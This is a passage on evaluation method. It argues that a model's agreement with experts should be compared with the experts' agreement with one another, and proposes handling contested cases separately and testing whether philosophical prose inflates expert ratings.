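of the time, and no model could do better. Two randomly chosen experts would agree with each other only about 77% of the time. A model that also agreed with a random expert 77% of the time would be as close to the experts as they are to one another, even though 77% sounds mediocre.

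The comparison of familiar and new cases needs clear answers, so it is reasonable to leave out cases that divide the experts. But dropping them entirely would lose cases like children's make-believe, where the boundaries of a concept are in doubt and philosophers have the most to argue about. Researchers could report those separately and check whether a model is less confident about them, as it should be.

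Good prose can also mislead experts. To measure this, researchers could show the philosophical version of each argument to half of the experts and the plain version to the other half. If the philosophical versions got higher ratings, the experts' ratings would also need correcting for style.
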